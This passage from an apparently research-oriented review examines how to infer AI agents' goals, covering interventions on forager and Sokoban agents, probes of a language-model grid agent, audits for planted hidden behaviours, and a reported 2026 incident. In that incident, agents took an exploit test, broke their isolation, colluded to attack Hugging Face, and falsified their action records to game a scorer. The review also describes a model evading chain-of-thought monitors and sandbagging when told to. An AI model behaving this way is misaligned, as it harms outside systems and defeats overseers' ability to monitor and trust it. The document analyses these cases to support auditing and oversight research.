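An intervention can also change an agent's need instead of its destination. *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) does this with simulated foragers that gather a resource from patches and use it up as they move. Each forager senses nearby patches and other foragers along nine lines of sight and receives its own energy level as an input. A recurrent network with 40 hidden units controls its speed and turning.

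These agents learned by simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning. In each of 2,000 generations, 300 foragers with slightly different weights shared one world, and the next generation's weights resembled those of the foragers that had ended with the most energy. Nothing rewarded the foragers for staying together, but one that can't see food may benefit from approaching another, which could be near some.

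When Chaturvedi and colleagues removed all the patches, ten trained foragers gathered until the average distance to the nearest neighbour was about 17 units. This distance stayed at about 36 units when the researchers switched off the foragers' ability to sense each other. Holding the foragers' energy level low made them gather more tightly.

In one trained network, 2 of the 40 hidden units tracked the energy level, and the researchers used these for a causal test. They placed a stationary forager 50 units in front of a free one. In some runs, they held the two hidden units at the value they normally have when energy is 10, although the free forager's energy was at least 20. In the other runs, they left the hidden units alone.

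| The forager's actual energy | Steps to reach the neighbour with the units held at "hungry" | Steps with the units left free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 1,411 |
| 25 | 507 | 3,192 |
| 30 | 627 | 8,476 |
| 35 | 709 | Did not arrive within 10,000 |

The effect is large, even though the network was still receiving the true energy level as an input. A hunger-like state represented by these units therefore appears to control how soon a forager approaches its neighbour.

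However, the neighbour stood straight ahead. A forager's top speed is about 0.5 units a step, so closing the 40-unit gap needed to count as arriving takes at least 80 steps or so. The forager that arrived in 86 steps must have walked almost straight there at nearly full speed. A lone forager normally circles in a small area, so holding the two neural units might just have stopped the circling and sent it forwards. The evidence against this explanation is that foragers that started with an energy of 10 and couldn't sense each other went on circling, so low energy alone doesn't make them walk in a straight line. Repeating the test with the neighbour off to one side, or absent, would show whether the forager heads for the neighbour or just walks forwards.

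It would also help to hold the units at their well-fed value in a hungry forager, which should delay its approach. Holding two unrelated units would serve as a control. Chaturvedi and colleagues caution that the size of the effect varies between networks trained from different random seeds.

### What a successful edit leaves open

An edit can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Bush and colleagues saw signs of this when they multiplied their vectors by a strength $\alpha$. Success was low when $\alpha$ was very small, rose as $\alpha$ increased, and fell again when it was large. Editing more squares raised success at low strengths but reduced it at high ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar when they strengthened the weights that carry plans forward. A 20 per cent increase let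 the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, when it had failed on any wider than 15. With a larger increase, plans got stuck in loops and the stored values became chaotic.

One precaution is to measure how unusual an edited state is. If $\mu$ is the average of the recorded states and $\Sigma$ their covariance, the distance

$$d(h') = \sqrt{(h'-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h'-\mu)}$$

counts a change as large if the network's states rarely vary in that direction. An edited state that lies much further out than nearly all the recorded ones deserves suspicion, whatever the agent then does.

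A failed edit is also hard to interpret. The Sokoban agent stores its plan in all three layers, so when a box edit at layer 1 fails in nearly half the levels, the plan in the other two layers may have overridden the edit. An edit may also fail because the researcher changed the right information after the network had already used it.

A successful intervention shows that an internal state influences behaviour, but doesn't fully describe the goal. If raising a unit's activity sends a forager east, the unit might stand for food in the east, danger in the west or just a turn to the east. Telling these apart takes further tests, such as starting the forager from the other side of the food. Even in their detailed account, Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, or explain when the agent switches from one box to another and why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes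 the plan needlessly.

The Sokoban results may also be unusually clean because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a researcher knows where to intervene to change the plan for one square. ForageWorld's standard agent has a hidden state with no spatial layout, sees little of its arena at a time and updates its memory only once per move. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A ForageWorld agent's plan could be much harder to find, or the agent might not have one.

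### An intervention for ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't report intervening on their agents' hidden states, so their decoders can't show what information the policy uses. Anyone with the saved networks could intervene on these states, without training new agents, to test which of the four explanations accounts for an agent's walk back to a food patch: a planned route, a remembered direction, a fixed habit or a reaction to food in view.

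The experimenter could start with pairs of arenas that are identical except that the only food patch lies 30 squares east of a central crossing in one and 30 squares west in the other. The agent finds the patch, eats and wanders off. The experimenter records its hidden state whenever it later comes to the crossing from the south, hungry and with no food in view. Using only arrivals from the south prevents the agent's heading from giving away where the food was. The difference between the two averages,

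$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{east}} - \bar{h}_{\text{west}},$$

is then a candidate for the memory of where the patch lies. Adding $v$ to the state of an agent that ate in the west moves it from a typical "west" state to a typical "east" one, so the edit should stay fairly close to states the network really visits.

After the edit, the experimenter removes all the food and watches where the agent goes. An agent that only reacts to visible food should be unaffected. One that remembers the patch should walk about 30 squares east and search there, where it has never eaten. A habit might also send the agent east, if the edit triggers a different sequence of moves. To check for this, the experimenter can use an obstacle to force the agent several squares north, since only an agent using a remembered place will correct its course.

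A different arena, modelled on the Sokoban trap, is needed to tell whether the agent is planning a route or following a remembered direction. Two parallel corridors, each much longer than the agent can see, lead from a junction towards a patch. While exploring, the agent has seen that one of them is blocked at its far end. It can't cut through, because the arena has no materials for making a pickaxe. The experimenter finds the average difference between the agent's hidden states at the junction when the left corridor is blocked and when the right one is, then uses it to swap the agent's memory of which is blocked. The patch stays in the same direction, so only an agent that takes the far end of the corridors into account has a reason to switch.

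| Explanation | Memory of the patch changed from west to east | Forced north on the way | Memory of the blockage swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | Walks east and searches there | Corrects its course | Enters the other corridor |
| Remembered direction | Walks east and searches there | Corrects its course | Enters the same corridor as before |
| Fixed habit | Carries on west, or starts a different sequence | Ends up too far north | Enters the same corridor as before |
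| Food in view | No change | No change | No change |

An agent could pass the corridor test without planning if it had learned to avoid any corridor it remembers as blocked. Some trials should therefore put the patch inside the blocked corridor, just short of the blockage. An agent following that rule would still stay out, while a planner would go in. Passing both versions would show that the agent combines its memories of the food and the route before it sets off, but not how many routes it compares.

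The experimenter should repeat each edit with random vectors of the same length and publish the result for every vector, since the Sokoban averages hid such large differences. Checking that edited agents still drink, sleep and avoid predators as usual would also help, because a change of direction means little if the edit disrupts all of these.

The edits would be most informative in agents trained without the position-prediction loss. If the edits redirected those agents too, the survival reward would have produced both the memory of the patch and the agents' use of it.

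## Language-model agents: combining behaviour, decoded beliefs and reasoning text

ForageWorld's agents have no language, so an experimenter cannot give them a goal in words or read their reasons for acting. A language-model agent takes its task from a written prompt, and many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is another kind of evidence about goals, although it may not accurately describe what produced the action.

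Arghal and colleagues combined behaviour with decoded beliefs. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text characters and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The prompt stated the goal, so the study tested whether a method for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs gives sensible answers when the goal is already known. It could not discover a goal that nobody had specified.

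### How the agent moved

The 300 test grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops. The agent made ten attempts at each grid. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The share of correct moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in the mazes. A low score in a maze is therefore poor evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the goal.

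The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, which they take as evidence that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. The test may be too weak to show this, because it detects a consistent rise or fall across grids. An agent that tends to move right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and these effects could cancel out. Measuring the size of the change on each grid, regardless of direction, would be more informative.

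The agent's tendency to go for a key when there was no door to open is the study's best evidence of a goal other than the stated one. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key, but only about 3 per cent of its moves were wrong, and roughly half of random wrong moves would go towards any given object. In another test, with two equally short paths and a key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The published results don't show how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it, so we don't know how much of this preference the key caused.

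The agent may have been following its prompt too readily, which is a simpler explanation than an association learned in training. For the key experiments, the prompt described how keys and doors work, emphasised that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and included an example grid with both. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol, or leaving keys out of the instructions, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

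### A blurred map

To decode the model's beliefs about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running the probe on every square produced a decoded map.

A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But a non-linear probe can also compute more of the labels itself, so the gap doesn't show that the model stores the map in a form it can use.

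The maps were blurred because the probe usually labelled the agent's and the goal's squares correctly but often gave neighbouring squares the same labels. It located walls less reliably. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The accuracy of the maps dropped from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think that the model's activations shift from the layout towards the next move as it reasons.

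### Was the agent wrong about the world?

Researchers can use the decoded map to check whether a wrong move was sensible given what the agent believed. Arghal and colleagues took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from the map, then compared the agent's move with the shortest paths on both the decoded map and the real grid. Their recovery rate is the share of moves wrong on the real grid that were right on the decoded map.

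Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the agent on an open floor. The only correct move is to the right, but the agent moves up. If the decoded map puts the goal one row too high, moving up is on a shortest path to the decoded goal, so the mistake counts as recovered. A move down would be wrong on both the true map and the decoded map, so it would not count. If an agent makes ten wrong moves and six of them are correct on its decoded maps, its recovery rate is 60 per cent.

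The average recovery rate was 57.9 per cent, so many failures seem to result from mistaken beliefs rather than a different goal. The rate was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. In the example, up is one of three possible wrong moves, so an agent that chose among them at random would have a recovery rate of a third. Arghal and colleagues don't compare their figure with a chance rate. They do report the opposite rate, the share of moves that were right in the real grid among those that were wrong on the decoded map. Together, the two rates imply roughly this split:

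| The agent's move was | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 89% | 66% |
| Right only on the decoded map | 1% | 13% |
| Right only in the real grid | 9% | 13% |
| Wrong on both | 1% | 8% |

If the decoded map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, the agent should follow it wherever the map and the real grid imply different moves. On the largest grids, the agent's moves matched the map and the real grid about equally often. On the smallest grids, they matched the real grid far more often, which suggests that the probe caused most of the errors in those maps.

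Arghal and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because allowing more candidates makes more moves count as correct. A good control would blur the real grid at random by the same amount and test whether it explains the agent's mistakes as well as the decoded map does.

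### Plans that were readable but hard to change

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so its prediction of one move couldn't inform its prediction of the one after. It got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time from those recorded before. The improvement is unsurprising, since the model had usually settled on a move in its reasoning text by then.

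The decoder's predictions further ahead are weaker evidence of planning. Before the agent reasoned, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. But agents often walk in straight lines. A decoder that predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time and then repeated it would do about as well if each move had a 65 per cent chance of matching the one before, since $0.415 \times 0.65^4 \approx 0.074$. Testing the decoder against this rule would show whether the activations contain a plan or only the direction of the first move.

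The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model used the information. They copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, choosing pairs of grids that called for different moves and that the model solved correctly. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only when they patched the text of the grid or the position just before the answer.

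The successful patches provide little evidence about the model's beliefs, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing the activations just before the answer is close to supplying a different decision. The failed patches don't prove that the map is irrelevant either, because a language model can recover information removed by a single edit by rereading its prompt as it reasons. The evidence that the decoded map guides behaviour is therefore much weaker than for the Sokoban agent, which took a different route when researchers edited its stored plan.

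No one has applied the combined method to a setting like ForageWorld's, where the agent sees only part of its world. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares, both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, retraced their steps unnecessarily and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The reasoning text dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with past moves, which helps to explain these mistakes and suggests a lack of ability rather than a different goal. More recent models may cope better.

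### Audits with a known answer

Another way to check these methods is to plant something in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, points out that the early games used only a handful of hand-built models, too few to show whether a technique worked on other models.

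*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained further not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

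| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
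| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trying a wide variety of prompts, much as changing an agent's environment can reveal a goal that wasn't apparent in familiar ones.

Tools that read or changed internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person may be able to label, helped little with any type of model.

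The activations may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could turn up relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use because it rarely called the tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Several tools also read activations on only 50 generic prompts, where a loyalty that affects answers about one country may leave little trace.

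Since every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. To test this, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three planted saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

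### Learning speed as evidence

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a different approach. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour should need less change to display it openly. If $e_p$ is the strength of the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the weights, they measure

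$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

where $e_1$ is its strength after training all of them.

Five of their test models misbehaved only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. For example, one left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5 per cent of the weights distinguished all five, and the researchers didn't need to know what triggered the behaviour. When they compared the five models with each other instead of with controls, the method matched four to the right behaviour but failed for the one that left tasks unfinished.

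They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody had planted this behaviour, which makes it a closer parallel to an emergent goal. With 5 per cent of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0 for both comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. However, safety training probably discourages those two behaviours more strongly than it discourages false claims about code, so the difference in learning speed may partly reflect that training rather than a tendency the model already had.

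As with altered environments, the auditor still has to guess which behaviour to test. Kane and colleagues also caution that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor may not need to start with a guess. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the main direction of change, to isolate what the fine-tuning added.

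These audits test detection methods, but most of the planted behaviours are not much like goals. A model that flatters users may just have a habit of flattery, and a model trained on documents may have learned a description of itself rather than a goal. Tools that succeed in these audits therefore might not find a goal that emerged from reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

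The problem arose outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' aims and published their conclusions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

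The agents' behaviour counts against the obvious motive of stealing the test answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, yet they carried on. According to their reasoning text, they did so because they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them unless they had found the answer in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

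The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The case shows why goals and beliefs have to be inferred together. The agents had the answers but didn't submit them, which is consistent with wanting to pass, given their false belief. To an observer who knew the real scoring rules but not what the agents believed, they would have seemed to want something other than a pass.

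An AI analyst also sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
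| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to pick a primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. This split is less certain than the overall conclusion because nearly all the agents gave both reasons. METR notes that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated them. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

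In a sample of 10 to 30 records, the agents often acknowledged that the activity was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded it was permitted. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents therefore did not simply misunderstand what they were allowed to do.

### Passing the test or helping the group

The impossible tasks, like CoinRun's moved coin, separate two goals that usually coincide, in this case solving the problem as instructed and getting a pass. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. An agent that cared only about solving the problem as instructed would have to give up on these, while an agent that wanted a pass would look for another way to get one. Many agents looked for another way. Whether getting a pass counts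 as an emergent goal depends on how the agents were trained. If training rewarded passing scores, they were pursuing something close to their reward, even though it conflicted with their instructions.

Helping other agents is a better candidate for an emergent goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test but would give the others information about the scorer. We would expect an agent that wanted only to pass its own test to refuse.

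However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. One still had plenty of budget but decided that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Another, which had devised one of these types of experiment, abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task was too great. The agents seem to have valued both passing and helping, and the clearest test of helpfulness would be whether an agent that still expected to pass would volunteer.

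It is also unclear whether the helpfulness was unspecified. One researcher quoted in the investigation said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases and may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The July investigation did not cover this, so we can't tell from it which of the agents' goals were subgoals, proxies or dispositions that no reward favoured.

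### How far to trust the inference

METR had unusually rich data, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for its three investigators to read in six days on site, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. They found that the AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and they could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately deceived them.

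There is some reason to trust the reasoning text. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no attempt to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look at it. An agent that doesn't expect its reasoning to be graded has less reason to invent a respectable motive. The investigators were unsure why the agents made this assumption, and a different model might not make it.

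Changing the agents' belief would have been a stronger test than reading about it. An experimenter could give fresh agents the same impossible tasks and tell some of them, credibly, that the scorer looks only at the final answer. Those agents should submit the answer and stop if they only want to pass, so any that keep investigating the scorer or helping the others must have some further aim. METR could not run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

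### When reasoning text reveals less

Inferences like METR's depend on models writing down incriminating thoughts, which may become less common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

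The card's measure, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, concerns how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. This is narrower than a general test of honesty. A monitor can therefore fail even when the model hides nothing, for instance if the model no longer needs to write out a step to take it.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also stresses that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The tests show that Astra can evade monitoring, but give little evidence that it would choose to.

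Changes in model design could make reasoning text even less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over the reported use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until none of a model's reasoning was visible. The Sokoban agent's reasoning is already hidden, and researchers found its plan only by decoding and editing its memory.

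If the July agents had left no reasoning text, investigators would still have seen that they had answers they didn't submit. The investigators could have guessed that the agents feared disqualification, but the same behaviour would have fitted agents that wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake. To tell these explanations apart, they would have had to rerun the agents under different scoring rules or decode the agents' beliefs about the scorer from their activations. Decoding those beliefs would require a much more reliable decoder than the one that produced blurred maps of a 15 × 15 grid.
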